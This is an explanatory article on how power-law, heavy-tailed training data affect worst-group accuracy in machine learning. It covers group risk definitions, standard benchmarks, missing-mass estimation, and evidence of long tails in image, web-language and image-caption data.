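# Power-law training data and worst-group performance: how a few common subgroups and many rare ones affect robust learning

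## Subgroups, environments, and average versus worst-group accuracy

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The examples rarely come in equal numbers from every situation in which people will use the program. A collection of chest X-rays may contain thousands of films from one large hospital and a few dozen from a small one, and a collection of English text contains far more of the standard dialect than of any regional one. Data are heavy-tailed when a few kinds of example are very common and the many rare kinds together still make up a sizeable share. The best-known case is a power law, in which a group's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank.

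Many researchers who study robustness (whether a model keeps working when conditions differ from those in training) regard this skew as a hazard. They worry that a model can fail on the rare kinds and still score well on average. Whether they are right depends partly on how one defines a group and partly on how one combines the groups' scores into a single number.

### Groups, environments and the training mixture

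A group (or subgroup, or subpopulation) is a part of the data that shares some property, such as a label combined with a background, a dialect or a task. An environment, or domain, is a group defined by where or under what conditions the data arose, such as one camera, hospital or game map. The term comes from work on causality, where each environment stood for a different intervention on the process that generated the data. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, drop that requirement and accept any informative partition of the data, which is the sense used here. Accuracy can differ widely between environments. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally arising shifts, a model that classifies land use from satellite images has 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

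Suppose there are m groups. Group g has its own distribution of inputs and labels, P_g, and makes up a share p_g of the training data, so that the shares sum to one and the training distribution is the mixture of the P_g with weights p_g. A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The risk of a model f on group g, R_g(f), is its expected loss on a fresh example from that group. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. There are three natural ways to reduce the m risks to one number:

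$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\sum_{g} p_g\,R_g(f) \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{g} R_g(f) \qquad R_{\text{unif}}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} R_g(f)$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group's weight in that average is its share p_g. Usually nobody chose those weights. In the medical setting of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a group is a set of patients who had the same combination of tests. Its share p_g reflects how often doctors ordered that combination, and may change as clinical practice does.

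*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple justification for worst-group risk, which can seem too pessimistic. If the model encounters the same groups after release, in unknown proportions q_g, its risk is the sum of q_g times R_g. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest R_g, and it equals the largest R_g when all the weight is on the worst group. The maximum over groups is therefore the worst risk over all possible proportions. A model that performs acceptably on its worst group will perform acceptably on any mix of those groups, provided the data within each group do not change.

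Weighting each example by 1/p_g gives the uniform risk, in which every group counts the same because the weight cancels the group's share of the data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the matching score as "adjusted accuracy". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines ERM over environments as this same equal-weight average, so its ERM matches ordinary training only when the groups are the same size.

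### A small example

In an invented example, a model decides whether a photograph from a wildlife camera contains an animal. There are four cameras, and half of each camera's photographs contain an animal, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Camera | Share of data | Accuracy | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% | 69.30 |
| B | 25% | 97% | 24.25 |
| C | 4% | 90% | 3.60 |
| D | 1% | 52% | 0.52 |

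The average accuracy is 97.7%. The uniform average is 84.5%, and the worst-group accuracy is 52%, barely better than a coin.

The average error does not limit the model's error on camera D. A group's share times its error can never exceed the average error, so the group's error is at most the average error divided by its share. For camera A, that bound is 2.33% / 0.70, or about 3.3%. For camera D, it is 233%, so the model could get every one of D's photographs wrong and still have an average accuracy above 97%.

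The same arithmetic applies to training. Raising accuracy on camera D from 52% to 92% adds 0.4 points to the average, but losing 0.6 points on camera A more than cancels that gain. If the gain on camera D requires that loss on camera A, a training procedure that minimises average error will not improve accuracy on camera D.

### Class imbalance, hidden groups and missing environments

Class imbalance concerns only the labels, as when a dataset has many photographs of dogs and few of pandas. Group imbalance can persist even after the classes are balanced. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, balanced the classes in a set of photographs with annotated attributes and found that the attributes within each class were still long-tailed. Balancing the attributes as well is nearly impossible, because each object has many of them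 and the number of combinations multiplies.

Bayes' rule separates the two effects. Split an input into core features c, which identify the class, and attributes a, such as colour or background, which vary within it. Then

$$P(y \mid c, a)=\frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c)}\cdot\frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a \mid c)}\cdot P(y)$$

Class imbalance affects predictions through the last factor, and attribute imbalance affects them through the middle one. If brown feathers are rarer among doves than among other birds, a model will be less confident that a brown dove is a dove, however many doves the dataset contains. The middle factor also covers spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in common groups but fail in rare ones.

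Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets, which they grouped by the dominant kind of shift. Retraining only the final classification layer on balanced samples helped considerably under class imbalance and spurious correlation but had no effect under attribute imbalance. The grouping is approximate because real datasets mix these conditions.

Sometimes the rare group is an unlabelled subset of a class. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The AUC was 0.94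 on the 80% of collapsed-lung cases in the test set that had a drain, but 0.77 on the rest, the untreated patients whom a detector could actually help.

However, rarity alone does not predict which hidden groups a model will classify poorly. In a second X-ray dataset from the same study, films showing surgical hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% but had an AUC of only 0.76, probably because its labels were unreliable and its visual signs subtle. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) similarly distinguishes subclasses that are inherently hard because they resemble a different class from those that do badly because they are small and ERM minimizes average loss.

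An environment may also be missing from training altogether, so that p_g is zero. Koh and colleagues call the task of handling such environments "domain generalisation", and reserve "subpopulation shift" for changes in the proportions of environments that the training data do contain. Reweighting cannot help with a missing environment, because it has no training examples to reweight. Zhao explains why by considering two labelling rules that agree wherever there are training data and disagree in the missing region. Both rules produce identical training data, so a learner returns the same model for both, and that model must fail under at least one of them. Rare and missing environments are not sharply distinct, since a group with three examples is for most purposes missing, and Koh and colleagues also point to environments that are present in training "at a very low frequency".

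### The three standard benchmarks

Most experiments on worst-group accuracy use the same three datasets, which Sagawa and colleagues brought together. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses them. In each dataset, a group is a label combined with an attribute that tends to accompany it.

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the accompanying attribute is gender. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Its attribute is whether the second sentence contains a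 negation word such as "never", which is correlated with contradiction in this dataset.

| | Training examples | Groups | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%), waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%), blond men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%), entailment with negation |

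The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough rare cases to measure. When researchers report average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training data, a convention that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still follows. The published average therefore estimates accuracy on data where waterbirds on land backgrounds are as rare as they were in training.

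Sagawa and colleagues ran ordinary training on all three tasks with overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. They used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the two image tasks and BERT, a language model, for MultiNLI.

| ERM accuracy | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
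| CelebA | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The models fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, so they had not ignored the rare groups. The problem was the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and on new ones. On Waterbirds that gap was 2.7 points on average and 40 points for the worst group. This complicates the lesson of the camera example, where optimising the average favoured sacrificing accuracy on camera D. An overparameterised model can fit every training example without making that trade-off, but it can still fail on new cases from a rare group.

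These benchmarks are limited as evidence about heavy tails because each has only four to six groups, too few to tell a power law from any other uneven split. In Waterbirds, the researchers also set the 95% figure themselves. The natural datasets in WILDS have far more groups: 323 cameras, 2,586 product reviewers, 8,421 code repositories, and 120,084 molecular scaffolds. Waterbirds may also overstate how well some remedies work. Madras and Zemel found that methods using environment labels had a much larger advantage over other methods on Waterbirds than on naturally occurring unusual photographs.

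Worst-group accuracy becomes harder to interpret as the number of groups grows. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the expected minimum of several noisy scores falls as more scores are added. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on every group and each group has 50 test examples. The measured worst-group accuracy will average about 85.5% with four groups and about 79% with 64, though the model's true accuracy is the same on every group. Small evaluation sets make the measurement noisy even with four groups. One Waterbirds validation split, in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, has 13 images in its smallest group, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by almost eight points.

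### The claim, premise by premise

The claim that skewed data hurt robust learning is really four claims, and evidence for one often gets counted as evidence for another.

1. **Real data are heavy-tailed over groups.** There are many rare groups, and together they hold too much of the data to dismiss. Testing this takes counts over hundreds or thousands of groups, which the three benchmarks cannot supply.
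2. **Models learn rare groups worse than common ones.** The ERM results above fit this premise. The surgical hardware films are an exception to it.
3. **The skew itself is the cause.** A rare group might instead be harder or have noisier labels. It might also just have too few examples in absolute terms, which a larger dataset with the same skew would cure. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change the groups' frequencies and hold the rest fixed.
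4. **A different training objective can repair the damage at an acceptable cost.** One candidate is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The cost to watch is accuracy on everyone else.

The first two premises can be true while the third is false, in which case balancing the data might achieve little or even do harm. The fourth premise does not depend on the third either, because giving more weight to a group with low accuracy may help it whatever the cause.

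## What a power law does to the number of examples per group

Four to six groups are few enough to inspect one at a time. With a thousand, it helps to have a formula for how many examples each group gets. Number the groups from the most common (rank 1) to the rarest (rank m). Under a power law, the group of rank i makes up this share of the data:

$$p_i=\frac{i^{-\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^{m} j^{-\alpha}$$

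Dividing by Z makes the shares sum to one. Doubling the rank divides the share by 2 to the power alpha, so a larger alpha makes frequency fall more steeply. At alpha = 0 all groups are equally common. At alpha = 1, roughly the value for words in English text, the second group is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. At alpha = 2 those fractions are a quarter and a hundredth.

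### A thousand groups and 100,000 examples

If we draw 100,000 examples independently from 1,000 groups, the expected count for the group of rank i is 100,000 times p_i. The normalizing constant Z is 7.485 at alpha = 1 and 1.644 at alpha = 2.

| Rank | alpha = 0 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,359 | 60,830 |
| 2 | 100 | 6,680 | 15,207 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,336 | 608 |
| 100 | 100 | 134 | 6.1 |
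| 246 | 100 | 54 | 1.005 |
| 500 | 100 | 27 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13 | 0.061 |

At alpha = 1, the last group gets about 13 examples, and the chance that it gets none is under two in a million. At alpha = 2, the top group takes 61% of the data, and expected counts fall below one after rank 246. The last group is absent with probability (1 − p_1000)^100,000, which is about e^(−0.061), or 94%. Summing each group's chance of appearing shows that a typical sample contains about 376 of the thousand groups and misses about 624.

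A much smaller dataset is enough to give the rarest group a given expected number of examples when the exponent is lower. For that group to have an expected 100 examples, the dataset must contain about 750,000 examples in total when alpha = 1 and about 164 million when alpha = 2.

A higher exponent (alpha) makes the data more unequal, but it also leaves a smaller share of it in the tail of rare groups. The groups after rank 10 hold 61% of the data at alpha = 1 and under 6% at alpha = 2. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) cites earlier work that calls alpha = 1 the "worst case" for ordinary training on text, because it combines a large imbalance with a tail that still holds most of the samples.

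### What the average hides

At alpha = 2, the 754 groups with expected counts below one make up three quarters of all groups but together hold only about 0.19% of the probability. A model that got every example from these groups wrong would lose about 0.2 percentage points of average accuracy. In many experiments, that is less than the expected difference between two training runs, so someone looking only at the average could miss the failure.

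At alpha = 1, the rarer half of the groups holds 9.3% of the probability, so complete failure on those groups would lower average accuracy by more than nine points. Smaller failures are still easy to miss. If accuracy on the rarer half were 20 points lower than elsewhere, the average would fall by less than two points, and complete failure on the rarest group alone would lower it by about 0.013 points.

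The exponent also affects how fast the average loss falls during training. Kunstner and Bach studied a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss. With alpha above 1, the number of steps needed to remove a given fraction of the avoidable loss does not depend on vocabulary size when the vocabulary is large, because a few common words account for most of that loss. With alpha = 1, removing 90% of it takes a number of steps that grows roughly as the vocabulary size to the power 0.9. At alpha = 2, the average loss can therefore fall quickly while the model makes almost no progress on most words.

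### Estimating the probability of unseen groups

Nobody can count the groups missing from a sample by looking at the sample. It is possible, though, to estimate how much probability they hold altogether. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is the number of groups that appear exactly once, divided by the number of examples:

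$$\widehat{M}=\frac{K_{1}}{n}$$

To see why this works, suppose we draw one more example after the first n. Its group is new exactly when the example is a singleton, meaning the only one from its group among all n + 1. The order of independent draws is arbitrary, so the last example is as likely as any other to be a singleton. The probability that its group is new is therefore the expected number of singletons among the n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1. The Good–Turing estimate replaces that expected number with the number of singletons observed in the first n examples.

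In the alpha = 2 example, about 159 groups appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.16%. That matches the average total probability of the roughly 624 missing groups. At alpha = 1 there are almost never any such single-example groups, and the estimate is correctly close to zero.

The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but its accuracy depends on that shape. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, showed that the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to one when the tail is heavy. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the relative error shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/(2 alpha), almost the best rate any estimator can achieve. At alpha = 2, halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. The theory also requires independent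 draws, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for words in a sentence.

### More data, more rare groups

Unlike a list of 1,000 groups, many real lists have no obvious end, since people keep coining words and starting code repositories. A fixed power law can extend over infinitely many groups only if alpha is above 1. Otherwise, the sum Z grows without limit and the shares cannot add up to one.

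Groups start to appear at around the rank where the expected count is one. Setting n times p_i equal to 1 gives i = (n/Z)^(1/alpha), so that rank moves outwards as n to the power 1/alpha. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give the precise result for the number of distinct groups K_n in a large sample:

$$K_n\approx \Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{n}{Z}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

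Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant factor. At alpha = 2 the formula becomes about 1.38 times the square root of n. Gnedin and colleagues use alpha for the reciprocal of the exponent. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) does too, and has the same growth law.

| Examples | Distinct groups | Groups with one example | Probability of unseen groups |
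|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 437 | 219 | 0.22% |
| 10 million | 4,370 | 2,190 | 0.022% |
| 1 billion | 43,700 | 21,900 | 0.0022% |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier example because the tail no longer stops at rank 1,000. In every row, half of the groups in the sample have a single example. Gnedin and colleagues show that this fraction tends to 1/alpha, so at alpha = 1.1 about 91% of the groups would have a single example.

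The expected number of examples in any particular group grows in proportion to the dataset size n. But a larger dataset also includes new groups with only one example each, so its rarest group stays just as small. More data can therefore solve the problem for a fixed list of groups, but not when the list includes every group that appears in the dataset.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) bounds the average generalisation gap for any deterministic training procedure that ignores the order of the examples, however large the model. It assumes a power law over distinct data points instead of groups. For an exponent alpha above 1, the bound shrinks as log n times n to the power −(1 − 1/alpha)/2, which apart from the logarithm is the square root of the rate at which the unseen probability shrinks. Steeper power laws therefore give smaller bounds, but the bound covers only the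 average, which can hide failure on a rare group, as it did for camera D in the earlier example.

### One small group or five hundred

Many experiments on robustness use one large group and one small one. Suppose the small group holds 9.3% of 100,000 examples, or about 9,300 examples of one kind. At alpha = 1, the rarer half of the groups holds the same share, but the power law spreads it over 500 groups of 13 to 27 examples each. Reweighting the smallest of these groups repeats the same 13 examples instead of drawing on 9,300 different ones.

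Testing is harder too. A random test set of 1,000 examples contains about 93 from the small group, but only about one example for every five tail groups. What a model learns from one tail group may carry over to another, so these counts alone do not determine its accuracy.

Fitting is uneven both when groups compete for the same parameters and when each group has its own, though to different degrees. *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories* (2023), a set of working notes, considers two competing groups with shares of 7/8 and 1/8. At the setting with the lowest average risk, a small change that helped the minority would raise the majority's risk by only a seventh as much. The notes also consider many groups with one parameter each. If training stops once every slope of the average risk is below some tolerance, the slope of group k's own risk can still be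 k to the power alpha times as steep as the top group's. At alpha = 2, that is a factor of 10,000 for the group ranked 100th, not counting the effect of having few examples.

### Which group is the worst?

In an open-ended tail there is always some group with no examples on which to measure a model's accuracy. Even among groups that appear in the dataset, the worst-group risk depends on how finely one divides them. A group's risk is a weighted average of its subgroups' risks, so at least one subgroup must have a risk at least as high as the group's. Splitting groups can therefore raise the worst-group risk but never lower it.

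*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how coarse groups can hide disparities between smaller ones. In a population split evenly by race and gender, a classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. Half of the men, half of the women and half of each race get a positive label, but no black women do.

The number of possible subgroups grows quickly, since n yes-or-no attributes define 2^n combinations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reaches 2,592 subgroups by combining three such attributes with three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. With enough attributes, each group contains one person, and the model's accuracy on it is either 0 or 1. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could even define a group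 as everyone the model misclassifies. Every imperfect model would then have a worst-group accuracy of zero, which makes the measure useless.

Their remedy is to consider only groups that simple rules over chosen attributes can define, so that all of them can be checked with a large enough sample. They also multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing the result with a tolerance, because estimates for small groups are noisy. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a group whose share is below the tolerance then has essentially no protection. This objection is serious for power-law data. With a tolerance of 1% and alpha = 1, 987 of the 1,000 groups in the worked example fall below the tolerance, and together they hold 58% of the data. These groups would have protection only as parts of larger groups that the rules also cover.

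Another approach is to set a minimum subgroup size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers the worst subpopulation above a stated share of the data, and examines how small that share can get before performance becomes unacceptable. In practice, analysts often set a minimum informally by leaving out small subgroups or merging them into a category such as "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that leaving groups out may further marginalise the people in them. But it also warns that standard summaries of the gaps between many small groups are biased because they ignore sampling noise.

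For product reviews, Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the lowest accuracy for any reviewer. The 10th-percentile accuracy is 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%. They include only reviewers with at least 150 reviews. Some such cutoff is necessary because if half of the groups had one test example each, as at alpha = 2, misclassifying a fifth of those examples would reduce the 10th percentile to zero.

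Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to report the uncertainty by giving an optimistic and a pessimistic score, taken from the upper and lower ends of a confidence interval for each group's accuracy. For a group with 13 test examples, 12 of them correct, their approximate formula gives scores of 100% and 80%. Choosing between the two scores means deciding who bears the burden of proof when data are scarce.

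## Evidence that real data are heavy-tailed over subgroups

The calculations above assumed a power law, which has to be checked by counting groups in real data. Plenty of evidence supports the claim that real data are heavy-tailed. It is much harder to establish that frequency follows a power law with a particular exponent, and the exponent matters because it determines how many groups a sample misses altogether.

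### Objects and species in photographs

In *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014) counted the examples of each object class in SUN, a collection of scene photographs in which annotators had outlined and named the objects. Windows and people were common, while coffins and ziggurats were very rare. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They plotted the counts this way and took the fit of a straight line as a sign that the counts follow a power law.

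Zhu and colleagues also studied groups within classes. They used PASCAL, another photograph collection, which is annotated with keypoints (landmarks on a body or vehicle), and treated each combination of visible and hidden keypoints as one group. For both buses and people, a few groups were common and many were rare. Most people in photographs are standing, but the rest are in many different unusual poses. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, later reproduced their plots to support a theory that assumes long-tailed subpopulations.

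Those photographs show what adults chose to photograph. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, avoided this by fixing small cameras to the hats of eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. From the parents' recordings of daily life, they selected 147 mealtimes, about 8.5 hours of video, and took one frame every five seconds. Four people then named up to five objects in each of the 5,775 frames. Each group is an everyday noun, so "mug" and "cup" count separately.

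The coders named 745 kinds of object. Seven of them, including tables, shirts and chairs, each appeared in more than 1,000 frames, and together they made up a third of reported sightings. Over three quarters of the kinds appeared in 25 frames or fewer. Faces are even more concentrated. According to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, three people account for about 80% of the faces that head cameras record in an infant's first year.

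Species counts look similar. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), which argues that the world is long-tailed, examines bird photographs from eBird members, street trees in Pasadena, and plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist users. In these collections, some species are very frequent and most have only a few specimens. For its experiments, the paper models the eBird curve by splitting species into a head and a tail and letting the number of images fall exponentially within each. This model is not a power law, because an exponential curve falls by the same factor with each step in rank, while a power law falls by the same factor each time the rank doubles.

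Photographs from automatic cameras are still skewed toward common species, even though no photographer chooses the subjects. Koh and colleagues point out that common species are much more likely to pass a wildlife camera and that endangered species are rare by definition, so they score models on their wildlife dataset with an average that weights every species equally. The dataset's 203,029 photographs come from 323 cameras, or about 630 per camera. This is good evidence that the data cover many environments, but weaker evidence of a heavy tail over them, because an average doesn't show how unevenly the cameras contribute.

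### Languages on the web

Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly publishes copies of a large part of the public web, and language model developers rely heavily on these copies for training text. A language detector assigns each page a main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English had 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish 1.3%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists Tagalog at 0.010%, Khmer at 0.009% and Maltese at 0.003%. English therefore has roughly 4,500 times as many pages as Khmer.

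The spread is wider still in Common Crawl's separate news collection. *Infini-News* (2026) compares the collection's five largest languages, which each gain millions of articles a month, with five low-resource ones. The low-resource set is four to six orders of magnitude smaller, and in some months the crawler finds no articles in those languages.

This is a steep decline, but it does not follow a single power law. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) sets page shares from a slightly earlier count beside each language's share of the world's speakers and of the data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets:

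| Language | Speakers | Common Crawl pages | Hugging Face data volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 57.4% |
| Russian | 3.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| French | 3.8% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At alpha = 1, the second language would have half of English's share, or about 21% of pages. Russian, in second place, has 6.5%, which implies an alpha of about 2.7. The shares fall much more slowly between second and seventh place, where alpha is about 0.3. They then fall faster again. Persian, which is among the top twenty languages, has 0.70%, which implies an alpha of at least 1.7 from seventh place to there.

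The size of the skew also differs between columns. English has 1.3 times as many speakers as Chinese, 7.5 times as many web pages and 57 times as much data on Hugging Face, where datasets that mix languages make up a further 35% of the volume. The skew in a model's training data thus depends partly on who publishes on the web and who prepares datasets. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's tiny share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. The 40.6% for English also combines the standard dialect with all the others.

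### Concepts in image-text data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made a much larger count of how often test categories appear in a model's original training data, and measured how accuracy varies with that frequency. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which produce pictures from text. Researchers often call tests of these models "zero-shot" because the models get no extra training on the test categories, but the original training data may already include them.

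Their groups are 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. In the 17 classification datasets, a concept is a class name, such as a species of fish or brushing teeth. In the two retrieval and eight image-generation datasets, it is a noun from a caption or prompt. They searched for these concepts in five training datasets, each with between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. They used a word index to search the captions and an automatic tagger to search the images, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both.

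The distribution of concepts had a very heavy tail in every dataset. Over two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset. A rare concept can still have a fair number of images, since one pair in a million is 400 pairs in LAION-400M, the largest of the five datasets.

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of frequency. If f is the number of matching pairs for a concept, then

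$$\text{accuracy}(f)\approx a+b\,\log_{10} f$$

where b is the gain from ten times as many pairs. Suppose b is 10 percentage points, an invented value. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 adds 10 points and takes 900 new pairs. Going from 100,000 to a million also adds 10 points, but takes 900,000. This is what the "exponential data" of the title refers to. The line cannot continue for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%, and some of the plots dip slightly at the highest frequencies.

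If frequency follows a power law, proportional to 1/i^alpha at rank i, this relation implies that accuracy falls by alpha times b points for every tenfold increase in rank. With alpha = 1 and b = 10, accuracy on the 1,000th most common concept would be 30 points lower than on the most common one.

The trend appeared in ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, though for the generators the plotted score rated how attractive the pictures looked. Udandarao and colleagues averaged the scores of concepts with similar frequencies and left out frequency ranges with very few concepts. The fitted lines therefore describe the typical concept at a given frequency, and individual concepts can score far above or below them.

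Models might do well on common concepts only because the many training pictures of those concepts include some that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and tested models trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

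Finally, they built a test called "Let It Wag!", with 130,000 pictures spread evenly over 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, the standard test of 1,000 object classes, with gaps of up to 20 points. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models that did better on ImageNet. A concurrent study by Parashar and colleagues of rare concepts in the larger LAION-2B dataset supports these results.

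None of this proves that rarity causes the low accuracy, though the evidence for the counts themselves is stronger. A wormsnake may be hard to tell from other snakes no matter how many pictures of it a model has seen, and removing near-duplicates of the test pictures does not control for that.

### Testing for a power law

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law because other distributions look nearly straight there too. The usual rival is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a group's size follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply together. Let x be the size of a group. The logarithms of the two densities are

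$$\ln p_{\text{power}}(x)=c-a\ln x \qquad \ln p_{\text{lognormal}}(x)=c'-\ln x-\frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first is a straight line in ln x and the second is a parabola. When the spread sigma is large, the parabola bends slowly. With sigma = 3, its slope changes by about 0.26 over a tenfold range of sizes, which is easy to miss by eye in noisy counts.

In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out what is now the standard procedure for testing whether data follow a power law. The analyst first chooses a minimum size, x_min, above which the law is supposed to hold, and estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood instead of fitting a line to a log-log plot. The analyst then measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. To judge whether this distance is too large, the analyst generates many artificial datasets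 from the fitted law and refits the law to each. The p-value is the fraction of these datasets whose distance is at least as large as that of the real data, and the power law is implausible if it is 0.1 or less. A higher value means only that the data do not rule the law out, so the last step is to compare the power law's likelihood with that of alternatives such as the lognormal.

Of the datasets above, the infants' objects come closest to passing. Clerkin and colleagues estimated a = 2.44 with x_min = 238 and reported a distance of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.96. They did not report a comparison with the lognormal.

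Their exponent is not the alpha used so far, because it describes how many groups have a given size instead of how size falls with rank. The number of groups larger than x falls as x to the power −(a − 1), and that number is also the rank of a group of size x. Turning the relation round gives

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{a-1}=\frac{1}{1.44}\approx 0.69$$

This decline is gentler than that of English words, and it applies only to kinds of object that appear at least 238 times. Seven kinds appear more than 1,000 times, so the fitted law implies that about 55 of the 745 kinds (7%) appear at least 238 times. With 55 data points, the ordinary version of the test would reject a power law at the usual 5% level only if the distance reached about 0.18, so the test is fairly easy to pass.

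The fitted curve does not hold for the other 690 kinds. It would put even the rarest object in about 39 frames, but over three quarters of the kinds appear in 25 or fewer. The real curve bends downwards, as a lognormal's would. The test therefore supports a power law among the common objects, but the rare ones, which matter most for robustness, are rarer than that law predicts.

The evidence for the other cases is weaker. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to a plot, and Udandarao and colleagues called their distributions heavy-tailed after plotting them. For languages, the slope changes, which is evidence against a single power law. It is safest to call all of these datasets heavy-tailed and to treat calculations with a fixed alpha, like those for the thousand groups above, as approximations.

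### How far the shape depends on the grouping

These curves may be a product of how people define groups, and there are good examples to support this objection. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced the COCO photograph collection, attributes SUN's long tail to its makers searching for types of scene and taking objects in whatever numbers those scenes contained. COCO's makers instead ensured that every category had a significant number of instances. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick then set out to label over 1,000 categories in COCO's 164,000 images. With this finer vocabulary, the same pictures had a long tail of categories with few examples.

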